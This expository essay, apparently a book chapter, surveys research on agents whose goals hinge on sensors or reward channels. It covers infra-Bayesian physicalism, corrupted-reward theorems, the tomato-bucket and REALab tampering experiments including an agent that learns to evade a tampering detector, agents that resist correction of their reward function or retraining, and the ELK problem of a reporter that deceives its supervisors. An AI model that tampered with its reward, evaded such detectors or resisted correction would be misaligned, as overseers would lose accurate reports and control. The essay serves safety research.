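In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Kosoy and Appel proposed that a goal should be about which computations the universe runs. They wanted to avoid hand-made bridge rules, including rules that link physics to whatever the agent values.

Rules that link physics to percepts can make an agent take strange ideas seriously. AIXI could consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until every pixel of its camera turns black, and then a constant of nature changes. "Every pixel is black" is a simple event in a model built around percepts, so the exception adds few bits to the program and the hypothesis loses little weight. The agent might then give weight to the possibility that covering its camera with a towel would change physics. In a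 purely physical description, the camera is a complicated object with no special role, so the same exception would need a far longer program.

A map like de Blanc's, from physical states to the things the agent values, has the same weakness. A hypothesis that already includes a rule for recognizing paperclips needs few additional bits to specify that the constant doubles if all the paperclips are red.

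Kosoy and Appel's agent instead has hypotheses about both the state of the physical world and the outputs of computer programs. It is uncertain about the outputs because it can't run every program. The agent is "infra-Bayesian", meaning it considers a set of probability distributions and judges each policy by the distribution under which that policy does worst.

A mathematical operation called the *bridge transform* turns each hypothesis into a belief about which programs the universe is running. As Kosoy explained on AXRP, the idea is to compare how the physical world would look if a program's output were 0 with how it would look if the output were 1. If the world would look completely different, the universe is running the program, but if it would look the same, the agent can't conclude that the program is running. For example, a pocket calculator working out whether a large number is prime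 is running that computation, because its display would be different if the answer were different. If there is a 20% chance that the battery is dead, the agent can be only 80% sure that the computation is running, because with a dead battery the display is blank whatever the answer.

The agent finds itself in the same way. It knows its own source code and checks whether the world would look different if that code responded differently to a given input. In Kosoy's example, if a hypothesis implies that the world depends on which hand the agent's program raises after the input "red room", the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. For the tank robot, a hypothesis predicts a percept of 1 if something in the world depends on what the robot's program does when it receives a 1. Nobody has to write a separate rule connecting the water, the lens and the register to the robot's input.

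The agent's loss function, which it tries to minimize, depends only on which programs run and what they output. It therefore applies to every hypothesis, whatever physics the hypothesis assumes. If the agent switches from a theory of atoms to one of quantum fields, it doesn't have to translate its goal.

To define a goal about diamonds, the designers choose a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a clear meaning. The relevant computation simulates that theory, and the agent wants the universe to run it with histories that contain a lot of diamond. Kosoy and Appel work out a simpler case in more detail, an agent that wants as many gliders as possible in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. (A glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid.)

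In a constructed version for the tank, the designers would write a program that simulates water in a tank, and the robot would want the universe to run that program with the water above the line. Photo and Write look useless for this, because a picture on the lens or a 1 in the register doesn't behave like water, and neither would change if the equations for water gave different results.

However, Kosoy says that an agent of this kind doesn't distinguish between a thing and a simulation of it. A computer simulating a full tank runs the computation as well as a real tank does, so the robot could simulate one and leave the real tank dry. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Kosoy, asked about a quantum world that contains a simulation of a classical one, and a classical world that contains a simulation of a quantum one. Kosoy confirmed that the loss function doesn't really distinguish between them.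 She suggested that some people will object to this and others will find it liberating, because they no longer have to worry about whether they live in a simulation.

An agent that cares only about its own percepts can reach its goal even more directly. Its goal is for the universe to run the agent's source code with pleasant inputs. In Kosoy and Appel's version, if several copies of such an agent exist, the best-off copy determines the loss. A robot that wanted percepts of 1 could apparently do well by simulating one copy of itself that receives only 1s. This would have the same effect as a delusion box without altering the robot's own sensors.

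In the comments on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a reader asked how the theory's physical states were supposed to solve ontology identification. Kosoy answered that they were not meant to. The theory's solution is to assert that computations are the correct ontology, and it provides ways to translate other ontologies into that one.

This relieves the agent of a task, but the designers still have to write the program that defines diamond. Kosoy and Appel note that a definition from everyday chemistry and one from quantum mechanics might agree in our universe and disagree in others, and they regard the choice as a matter of definition. They don't yet know how to handle a theory of physics that involves chance. They also suggest that human values aren't very different from a goal about diamonds, because a "theory of people" implicit in the brain could define them. Wentworth's problem is how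 to access that theory.

### When more computations are always better

The original version of the theory puts an odd restriction on goals, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. Roughly, the agent can never prefer that a program *not* run.

This is because a more detailed description of the world may always reveal further computations. Seemingly empty space might be running any program at some unexamined scale. The bridge transform can therefore show that a program is running, but never that it isn't. The agent judges each policy by its worst case, in which the program runs whatever the agent does, so wanting a program not to run would be pointless.

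Kosoy gives a small example in the comments. An agent cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room, and the universe may run either experience, both or neither. Writing L for the loss, the principle requires

L(neither) ≥ L(red only) ≥ L(both) and L(neither) ≥ L(green only) ≥ L(both).

The agent may prefer red to green or green to red, but it has to rank "neither" worst and "both" best, even if it strongly dislikes green rooms.

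For an agent that cares only about its own experience, death is then the worst outcome, and another copy of itself can never make things worse. Kosoy and Appel note that this is an obstacle to getting such an agent to shut down. For other agents, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything they care about. Most people can imagine worlds they would consider worse than nothing, and Kosoy called this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory.

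Kosoy and Appel expected that an AI that learns a person's values and pursues them under this restriction would get nearly optimal results in all probable scenarios, with two kinds of exception. The AI might choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and a future that is even worse. It might also create several disconnected worlds, some of them bad, though they saw little incentive for it to do this. They added that they could easily have overlooked other failures.

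Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the restriction. Ogren credits Kosoy with all the mathematics. The revised bridge transform takes the possibilities the old one allows and keeps those in which physics reveals as little as possible about programs' outputs. An agent can then conclude that a program isn't running, and a goal can count a computation as bad. The owner of the tank could, for example, ask for a world in which no computation of a suffering fish is running.

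Ogren shows a drawback of the revision using a world with one possible physical state and one fact about computation, which is either 1 or 2. An agent that knows nothing about how the two are related confidently concludes that physics has no connection to the fact. If the agent then learns that the fact is 1, it concludes that physics does reveal the fact. Learning more should only rule possibilities out, but here it restores one the agent had excluded. Kosoy and Appel had mentioned a similar escape from monotonicity in their original paper, but they called it cheap and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn in some way.

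Whether it does is still open, because neither version has a developed theory of learning, which Ogren considers the biggest remaining gap. Any such theory will also need assumptions about the agent's records. Kosoy and Appel's agent treats an action as under its control only if the universe really ran the history that the agent remembers. If somebody starts a copy with invented memories, the agent treats the copy's behavior as outside its control, since otherwise it could never trust its memory enough to learn from it. Ogren likewise lists an uncorrupted memory among the conditions for formal guarantees, so the guarantees would not cover a tank robot whose stored percepts somebody had edited.

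## Corrupted sensors and reward channels in theorems and simulated worlds, 2016 to 2021

An edited memory is one of many ways an agent's data about its goal can be wrong. From 2016, researchers at DeepMind and the Australian National University studied such errors with theorems and small simulated worlds. They worked in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward.

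The standard model in that field is the Markov decision process. The world is always in one of a set of states, the agent's action determines how probable each next state is, and each state has a reward. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave each state two rewards. The *true reward* R_true(*s*) is what the state *s* deserves according to the designers' intentions. The *observed reward* R_obs(*s*) is the number the agent receives there. A corruption function *C* links the two:

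R_obs(*s*) = *C*ₛ(R_true(*s*)).

The function *C*ₛ can differ from state to state. In one of their hypothetical cases, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, *C*ₛ turns every true reward into 1, and elsewhere it leaves the reward unchanged.

The agent always knows which state it is in, so only its reward can be wrong. A tank robot in this model would know that a photograph was covering its lens, but not whether the reward of 1 it received there was correct.

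### The no-free-lunch theorem

Everitt and colleagues judge an agent by its *regret*, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows the world exactly. An agent's worst-case regret is its highest regret across all the worlds it might face.

Suppose that the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and that any true reward function and any corruption function might be the real one. Then for every policy π, starting state *s*₀ and number of turns *t*, the worst-case regret satisfies

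**Reg(π, *s*₀, *t*) ≥ ½ × max over all policies π′ of Reg(π′, *s*₀, *t*).**

The best possible agent's worst case is therefore at least half as bad as the worst possible agent's.

A constructed example with two states shows why. The tank has a left valve and a right valve, and the robot spends each turn at one of them. It observes a reward of 0 at the left valve and 1 at the right. Two different worlds produce these observations:

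| | True reward, left valve | True reward, right valve | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 0 | 1 | None |
| World B | 1 | 0 | Both rewards arrive reversed |

The robot gets the same data in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it spends *k* of the *t* turns at the right valve, it earns a true reward of *k* in World A and *t* − *k* in World B. An agent that knew which world it was in would earn *t* in either, so the robot's regret is *t* − *k* in A and *k* in B. These add up to *t*, so one of them is at least *t*/2, half the regret of the worst possible agent. A robot that divides its time evenly never has a regret above *t*/2, so the bound can't be tighter here.

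The general proof similarly pairs every world with a second one, replacing each true reward *x* with 1 − *x* and adjusting the corruption so that the observed rewards stay the same.

Everitt and colleagues don't find the result surprising, because if any corruption is possible, the observed reward carries no information about the true reward. An agent can learn from the reward it observes only if it starts with some assumption about how the two are related. In the terms used for the tank robot, its bridge hypotheses have to rule out some kinds of corruption.

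### Treating the reward as evidence

Everitt and colleagues make the natural assumption that only a few states are corrupt. To make the agent's task easier, they also assume that it can reach any state, that it can stay wherever it likes, and that high true rewards are common. They then compare two agents that start with a probability for each possible world. One maximizes the observed reward, while the other maximizes the true reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence about it.

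The true-reward agent has a world goal and accounts for possible corruption, yet both agents can do almost as badly as possible. For any number *n* of states that might be corrupt, there are sets of worlds in which their average regret per turn approaches 1 − 1/*n* in the long run, even if at most two states are actually corrupt. When *n* is 10, this limit is 0.9 out of a possible 1.

The true-reward agent fails because it cannot find out which states are corrupt. After visiting all of them, it usually prefers the state whose observed reward is the strongest evidence of a high true reward. If that state is corrupt, no later observation reveals the mistake.

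### Reports from other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so nothing can contradict an inflated reward. Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled* reinforcement learning, in which the agent also gets reports about states it is not in.

Take the two valves again, and suppose the robot knows that at most one of the two places is corrupt.

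| What the robot observes | True rewards (left, right) that remain possible |
|---|---|
| At the left valve, 0 for the left valve. At the right valve, 1 for the right valve. | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| At each valve, 0 for the left valve and 1 for the right valve. | (0, 1) |

In the ordinary case, either the 0 or the 1 could be false. In the decoupled case, any answer other than (0, 1) would require both places to be corrupt, which the robot knows is impossible.

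If the robot has reports from only two places and they disagree, it cannot tell which is correct. Suppose it can also get reports at its charging dock. At the right valve it receives a 1 for the right valve, but at the left valve and the dock it receives a 0 for that same valve. Since at most one place is corrupt, the two matching reports must be correct, and the right valve does nothing for the tank.

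In general, let *q* be the largest number of places that could be corrupt. An agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can get reports on each one either from a place it knows to be safe or from more than 2*q* places. In the latter case, correct reports always outnumber false ones. The theorem also gives a limit on the expected learning time:

4*D* × |*A*|^(2*D*) × |*S*|³,

where |*A*| is the number of actions, |*S*| is the number of states, and *D* is the expected travel time between the two states that are hardest to travel between. With four actions and a *D* of 10, the middle factor alone exceeds a trillion. The theorem shows that learning is possible, but the random exploration in its proof would be far too slow for practical use.

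Some sources of information satisfy the condition better than others. A person in a secure laboratory can evaluate any situation the agent describes, and a story can be about any place. A person's actions are less informative because they mainly show which nearby states the person prefers.

According to Everitt and colleagues, researchers disagreed about whether *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, in which an agent infers what a person wants from what the person does, is vulnerable to corruption. Some thought such an agent would be safe because it uses its data as evidence and has no incentive to falsify them. Others thought it was as vulnerable as any reinforcement learner.

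Everitt and colleagues answer with an example in which the agent goes wrong. In state 2, the agent sees the person choose the action for staying there, but half of the time it ends up in state 1 anyway. The person may want state 2 but be able to keep the agent there only half of the time. Or the person may want state 1 and be able to move the agent there only half of the time, while the agent misperceives the person's action whenever it is in state 2. Both hypotheses predict the same observations. If the agent considers misperception unlikely, it settles in state 2, and if the person wanted state 1, its regret is as high as possible. Because this example is more contrived than those that defeat an ordinary reinforcement learner, Everitt and colleagues think these agents may be less vulnerable.

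The theorem assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on which state a report describes. A person who is wrong about one valve would give the same wrong report everywhere, so a majority vote wouldn't correct it.

### Choosing at random among good states

An agent without such reports can still reduce its risk by maximizing less strictly. A *quantilizing* agent visits every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ, and stays there. Under the easy conditions described above, a suitable threshold keeps its average regret per turn to at most

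1 − (1 − √(*q*/|*S*|))².

If no more than 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the limit is about 0.06.

Everitt and colleagues tested the idea in AIXIjs, software that demonstrates AIXI and other learning agents in a web browser. Their world was a grid of 25 tiles, with one corrupt tile that had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one to four goal tiles that had a true reward of 0.9. The table gives average rewards per turn after a million turns, over 100 runs.

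| Agent | Goal tiles | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 4 | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 4 | 0.915 | **0.765** |
| Q-learning | 1 | 0.923 | 0.009 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 1 | 0.979 | 0.049 |

With four goal tiles, the quantilizing agent earned almost as much observed reward as the Q-learner and about 80 times as much true reward. With one goal tile, it did little better than the Q-learner, because its method relies on good states outnumbering corrupt ones.

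Q-learning estimates how much reward each action in each state will eventually bring, and updates the estimate after every step. It has no world model, so it doesn't represent why a tile gives a high reward or hold any belief about its sensors. The Q-learner learned to stay on the corrupt tile because the observed reward was highest there.

*AIXIjs* (2017) describes another test world, in which one tile lets an agent modify its own sensors. From then on, every reward it receives is the largest whole number the software can handle safely, about 10¹⁶. An agent that plans as AIXI does predicts its percepts, so it could choose the tile because it expects the altered rewards. Its choice would then depend on a correct belief about its sensors, and its percept goal would cause the tampering.

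### Causal influence diagrams

Everitt and colleagues' reward-tampering paper addresses the same problem but leaves aside how an agent learns. It uses causal influence diagrams, as the earlier analysis of the fitness tracker did, to identify which parts of the world the agent would have a reason to change.

In these diagrams, squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it maximizes and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a square means that the agent knows something when it makes that decision. For a tank robot that maximizes its observed reward, three paths lead from its action to its reward:

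- action → water → image → reward
- action → image → reward
- action → scoring program → reward

The designers want the robot to use the path through the water. Photo uses the path straight to the image, so it is input tampering. Rewriting the program that scores the image is reward-function tampering. Everitt and colleagues also count interference with the program's output as reward-function tampering, so Write belongs in that category too.

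In the diagrams, an agent can have a reason to influence a variable only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to something the agent maximizes. If every path from that variable to the reward passes through a later decision by the agent, the agent's only reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative.

The rules can show that an incentive is absent but not that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing *may* affect another. A remedy for tampering therefore has to remove every path that runs through the sensor or the program without passing through the water.

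### Planning with the current reward function

The remedy for reward-function tampering is to have the agent evaluate future states with its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. Let Θₜ be the reward function installed on turn *t*. A standard agent on turn *k* maximizes the sum of R(*S*ₜ; Θₜ) over future turns, so it gains if a later function gives higher rewards. The modified agent maximizes the sum of R(*S*ₜ; Θₖ), which applies the function installed on turn *k* to every future state.

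The tank robot would predict the image each action leads to and score that image with its current program. After Write, the image would still show a low tank, so Write would score 0, but Photo would still score higher than Fill.

Two versions of this agent react differently when somebody wants to correct a mistaken reward function. One takes into account that its later actions will follow whatever function is then installed, so it has a reason to keep the present function, even a wrong one. The other plans as if its present function would guide all its later actions, so it has no reason to prevent or cause a change.

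Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid containing rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds in a goal area, but the installed function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function itself by stepping on certain tiles. This is how an ideal agent of each type would behave:

| Agent | What it does about its reward function | What it collects |
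|---|---|---|
| Standard | Changes it to reward both rocks and diamonds | Both |
| Plans with the current function, anticipates changes | Avoids the user and the special tiles | Rocks |
| Plans with the current function, ignores changes | Leaves it alone and doesn't avoid the user | **Diamonds** |
| Learns the intended function from the user | Goes to the user as soon as possible | **Diamonds** |

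The results depend on assumptions that are easy to miss. One is that the reward function is private. If others could read it, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate. An agent that anticipates changes might also alter its reward function just to learn from the user's reaction.

The learner in the last row treats what the user says as evidence about a fixed, intended reward function. It has no reason to falsify that evidence, although it might have a reason to gather more by unpleasant means, such as interrogating the user. Nobody ever observes the intended function, so the agent can't learn from its data how the user's statements relate to the user's wishes. The designers have to supply that link, which works like a bridge axiom for the user's wishes. If they assume that the user always acts sensibly, the agent may misinterpret a statement it has tampered with.

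### Computing reward from beliefs

None of this stops Photo. Everitt and colleagues represent input tampering by writing an observation as *O*ₜ = O(*S*ₜ; Θᴼₜ), where Θᴼ describes how the observation depends on the task-relevant features of the state. Θᴼ corresponds to the true bridge between world and percept, and an agent tampers with its input when it pushes Θᴼ outside the range the designers intended.

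In one example, the agent sees four tiles of the grid through a camera and can tape pictures of diamonds to the lens. An agent that maximizes observed reward covers its whole view with fake diamonds and then walks to the goal area.

One possible solution is a reward function that depends on everything the agent has done and seen. It could reward the agent only for taking one step up, one step right and then stopping, which moves a diamond into the goal area. But anyone who knew those steps could just program the agent to take them.

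The more promising solution develops Hibbard's idea of computing utility from a learned model. As the agent learns to predict its observations, it summarizes its history in a *belief state*, such as a list of probabilities for different water levels. The reward function receives the belief state as its input, in place of the camera image. For the tank robot, the remedies change the scores as follows:

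| How the robot scores an action | Fill | Photo | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the observed reward | 0.9 | 0.95 | **1.0** |
| By applying its present program to the predicted image | 0.9 | **0.95** | 0 |
| By its predicted belief about the water, if its model is accurate | **0.9** | 0 | 0 |

The robot in the last row fills the tank only if the link between the water and the robot's observations meets several conditions.

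First, the reward function has to match the way the model encodes its beliefs. One model might represent 90% confidence in a full tank as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). If further training turned the first model into the second, the reward function would start to reward a low tank, although nothing about the tank had changed. An agent that anticipates this may resist having its model retrained, but it has no reason to resist if it ignores such changes in its planning.

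Second, the observations must sometimes show whether the task is done. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent the water only if some future observation could depend on the water. If somebody glued a photograph of a full tank over the lens before training began, the robot could always predict the image correctly without representing the water. The diamond example avoids this problem because the agent starts with a clear view and can restore it by trying to add a fifth picture, which makes all the pictures disappear.

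Third, the model has to be accurate about what the agent's actions do. A robot that had mistakenly learned that the action Photo fills the tank would still cover its lens.

The designers also have to choose the right state to reward. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* proves, under an additional assumption, a version of Hibbard's claim that agents with goals about the state of their world model don't delude themselves. Without that assumption, a utility function can directly favor self-delusion. A picture on the lens is part of the world, just as the water is, so a goal computed from the world model could still be about the picture.

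In that paper, Everitt and colleagues worked out how ideal agents would behave and reported no experiments. Some of them also helped build simulated worlds in which real learning agents could tamper with their sensors or reward channels.

### A bucket that makes tomatoes look watered

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents several small grid worlds that test agents for unsafe behavior. In one of them, the agent waters tomato plants by walking over them, and each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out on every turn. The agent's reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. One cell contains a bucket, which the agent can put over its head. While the agent stays in that cell, every tomato looks watered, but the plants keep drying out. Of the tomatoes that were wet when the agent put on the bucket, about half would be dry after 23 turns, and about 95%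 after 100 turns, the maximum length of an episode.

Leike and colleagues kept a separate score, hidden from the agents, of how many tomatoes were really watered. They trained two deep reinforcement learners, A2C and Rainbow, for a million turns each. They used 20 random starting points per agent and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both agents learned to get a high reward from the bucket and did badly on the hidden score.

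Each agent was a small neural network that received the grid as a table of numbers and learned which moves led to high rewards. Neither had a world model, and nothing in their training required them to represent a dry tomato behind the bucket. They had therefore been trained to choose the bucket, as the Q-learner had been trained to choose the corrupt tile.

Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the test may seem unfair, because the agent has no obvious way to tell whether the bucket only changes its view or is a clever solution, like turning on a sprinkler.

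An agent with a world model could find out whether a sprinkler was keeping the tomatoes wet by waiting 23 turns, taking the bucket off and looking. If ten tomatoes were wet at the start and there was no sprinkler, the chance that all ten would still be wet is only about 1 in 1,000. The two agents in the experiment could have the same experience, but it taught them to stay in the bucket, because their reward fell when they left it.

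### REALab, where feedback is an object

In most simulations, the reward reaches the agent through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can alter. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) removed that channel. Its agents collect apples in a three-dimensional world, and all feedback passes through registers, which are physical objects in that world that the agents can push, carry and throw.

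A typical register is a pair of blocks, and its value is the distance between them along one axis. If the base block is at position 0, the system stores a reward of 1 by putting the other block at position 1. If the agent moves that other block to position 50, the register's value is 50 until the system next writes to it. If the agent instead moves the base block to −50, every later reading is 50 too high, because the system still places the other block relative to where the base block used to be.

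Kumar and colleagues describe how three types of agent behaved in a task where small apples are worth 1 point each and a large apple is worth 10 points but ends the episode. The agent has to stand on a sensor to open the door to the large apple. An agent that maximized the reward in its register ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them away. An agent that learned to imitate a demonstrator collected apples and left the blocks alone. The third agent, which maximized a supervisor's advice about each step, collected apples until its route took it next to a register, then picked the register up.

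The experimenters can measure the error exactly by comparing the value the system wrote with the value the agent read. But Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers with its feedback from one that fails to maintain the register.

### Asking about one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used REALab to test a remedy. A supervisor gives *approval*, a score for how good an action is, including its later consequences, so the agent only has to maximize the score of its next action. To decouple this feedback from the action it carries out, the agent picks two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. It then makes the action it asked about more or less likely, depending on the answer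 in the register.

A constructed example shows why this works. The tank robot chooses between Fill and Nudge with equal probability. The supervisor's approval is 1 for Fill and 0 for Nudge, but carrying out Nudge moves a block and adds 5 to the register's value.

| Action the robot asks about | Average reading if it always asks about the action it takes | Average reading if it picks the two independently |
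|---|---|---|
| Fill | 1 | (1 + 6) / 2 = **3.5** |
| Nudge | **5** | (0 + 5) / 2 = 2.5 |

Training favors Nudge when the robot asks about the action it takes. If the robot instead picks the action it asks about independently of the action it takes, the extra 5 points raise both averages equally, and Fill keeps its 1-point lead. Uesato and colleagues prove more generally that, when the two are picked independently, corruption that adds the same amount whatever the agent asks leaves the average update unchanged.

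The proof doesn't cover other kinds of corruption. If Nudge adds 5 points only to answers about Nudge, the average for Fill is 1 and the average for Nudge is 2.5, so the robot learns to nudge. An assistant that persuaded its user to approve of one particular bad habit would cause this kind of corruption. If the register were permanently stuck at one value, the robot could learn nothing from it.

Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the register was ever wrong by more than 10 points. These are some of their results for the apple task, averaged over two training runs of each agent:

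| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with rewards in a register | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | **6%** | **13.7** |
| Standard, with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

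The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from disturbing the blocks, so its 6% roughly shows how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The best decoupled agent disturbed them no more often. Much of the improvement came from replacing rewards with approval of single steps, though. Among the Q-learning agents, this change reduced tampering from 78% to 26%, and decoupling reduced it further to 12%.

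Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on labeled examples to detect tampering. When tested on a standard agent not used in its training, the detector flagged every episode with tampering. They then trained a new agent with a penalty for detected tampering, and this agent learned to evade the detector. It spun between the two blocks, moved each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

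Decoupled approval requires the supervisor to know which actions are good, but not to recognize tampering. In the experiments, this knowledge came from a network that had already learned the task from secure rewards. A designer without secure rewards would need a human supervisor with equally good judgment.

The REALab agents had no explicit world model for planning. Their networks had some memory and may have kept track of a block that was out of view, but training only adjusted which actions they preferred. An agent that carries a block away has learned that high readings follow. It need not believe anything about what the blocks measure, and these experiments did not test whether it did. Decoupled approval changes what training reinforces, so it can reduce tampering without giving the agent a correct belief about its register.

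### Later work with language models

Researchers have since adapted some of these tests and ideas to language models. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes wireheading, in which an agent interferes with how its reward is computed or observed, from other ways of exploiting a faulty reward. It recommends designs that prevent agents from controlling their reward signals. In their earlier paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues were doubtful about relying on such isolation, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defenses.

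*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses five of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds. In one, a box blocks the agent's way. Pushing it straight into a corner, where it can't be retrieved, earns an observed reward of 45 but a true reward of 35. A short detour earns 43 by both measures. The agents read a description of the grid that never mentions safety or hidden rewards, and have to learn from experience what is dangerous. Like a report from another state, a one-bit danger signal can help because it can contradict the observed reward.

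A language model can also fail in these worlds without any corruption of its reward. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to walk around a block of lava on a grid of text characters. It miscounted the columns and concluded that it was below the gap beside the lava, but it was still below the lava itself. Its next step up ended the episode with a penalty of 51 points.

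## Reporting what happened rather than what the camera shows, 2021 to 2026

The people who built the tomato gridworld could count the dry plants behind the bucket because they had written the simulation. People who supervise a more capable system may have only its cameras to go by, so they can't label the cases in which the cameras are wrong. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, asked whether supervisors could find out what happened from the system itself. A system that accurately predicts what a camera will show when its view is false may have to represent whatever makes the view false.

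### The guarded diamond

Their example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and remotely operated devices that guards a diamond. Nobody can work out by hand how to use all the devices against a skilled thief, so an AI system operates them. Its main part is a *predictor*, a neural network that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People rate how good some of the forecasts look, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. The system then searches for a sequence of actions whose forecast footage gets a high rating.

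These ratings give the system a percept goal. Suppose one plan stops the thief, while another lets him leave with the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. The forecasts for both plans show a diamond on its pedestal. People can't tell the plans apart by reading the lists of actions, because the plans are too complicated to follow.

The predictor forecasts what the camera would show under each plan. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it on the lens, the predictor can reliably forecast that the camera will still show a diamond only if something in its computation represents the picture. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is the problem of training a system to report such facts when asked.

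Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to plain questions, such as "Is the diamond still in the room?", in situations where the answer doesn't depend on exactly how the terms are defined. ELK therefore doesn't require the exact definition of diamond that Soares's diamond counter needs. It still includes a form of Wentworth's pointers problem, because somebody has to find what in the predictor's model the question refers to.

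### Two reporters with the same training record

The designers add a *reporter*, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. They train it on cases where people are sure what happened, because a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is clumsy enough for people to notice.

To examine what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows that show which variables depend directly on which others. The person's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in the robber's bag". The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space.

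A *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the person's. It finds the points that contain the diamond and checks whether they lie inside the vault. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the forecast footage, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. The two answer the question "Is the diamond in the room?" as follows:

| Situation | Can people label it correctly? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
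|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in place and the camera works | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The diamond is gone and the camera works | Yes | No | No |
| The diamond is gone and a crooked photograph covers the lens | Yes | No | No |
| The diamond is gone and nobody could detect the tampering | **No** | **No** | **Yes** |

Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its errors on the labeled cases. The translator and the simulator give the same answers in all these cases, so they have the same error. More cases of the same kind would not help, as with the labeled images of the tank. Which one training produces therefore depends on something other than the labels, such as which is easier to find.

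Human labeling mistakes favor the simulator. If 50 of 10,000 labels are wrong, a perfect translator fails to match those 50, while a simulator that reproduces the mistakes matches all 10,000.

If the reporter is a human simulator, the SmartVault is no safer than before. Any plan that would fool a person watching the footage also gets a reassuring answer from the reporter, so the search still favors such plans.

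### More sensors, better labels and a penalty

Installing more sensors may not solve the problem, because a more capable planner could find a plan that fools all of them, and a human simulator would then report that the diamond was safe.

Christiano and colleagues think independent sensors are worth having but don't want to rely on them, because more sensors make deception harder without removing the system's incentive to deceive. People would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it.

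Their first remedy is to train the reporter on labels from somebody who knows more than the footage shows. A human operator runs the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets the case wrong, while the translator gets it right.

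The counterexample is a reporter that imitates a more thorough person who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter matches the operator's labels as well as the translator does, but it fails later, when the system exploits something no person would have thought of, such as an unknown effect in transistors that corrupts the camera's memory. AI assistants could teach people about some of these effects, but Christiano and colleagues point out that teaching people everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation than training the predictor did.

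The second remedy relies on the fact that the predictor must compute the theft before it can compute how the theft will look on camera. A translator can answer as soon as the theft appears in the computation, but a human simulator needs the finished forecast. The designers could therefore penalize a reporter both for relying on late stages of the predictor's computation and for the amount of computation it does itself.

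Christiano and colleagues respond with a counterexample in which a robber rigs the camera, then steals the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. In the training cases, "the diamond is in the room" and "a person will believe the diamond is in the room" always agree. A reporter can save computation by answering as soon as it has established either one. Once the camera is rigged, a person is certain to believe the diamond is safe, so this reporter answers "yes" before the predictor has computed whether the theft happens. The translator has to wait for that result and therefore receives a higher penalty.

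A penalty for complexity can fail if the predictor is large enough, because the human simulator may then be simpler than the translator. The translator can become more complex as the predictor grows, while the simulator's complexity depends on how people reason.

These counterexamples describe ways training could go wrong in some possible world, but they don't show that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues don't rule out that a penalty on computation could favor the translator if the training cases are well chosen. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that some solution works even in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

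### Fake diamonds in Python

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) gave researchers a way to score solutions to part of the problem. It starts with a language model trained to predict several measurements of an event. The task is to turn this model into a detector of whether the event really happened, using only the measurements as training labels.

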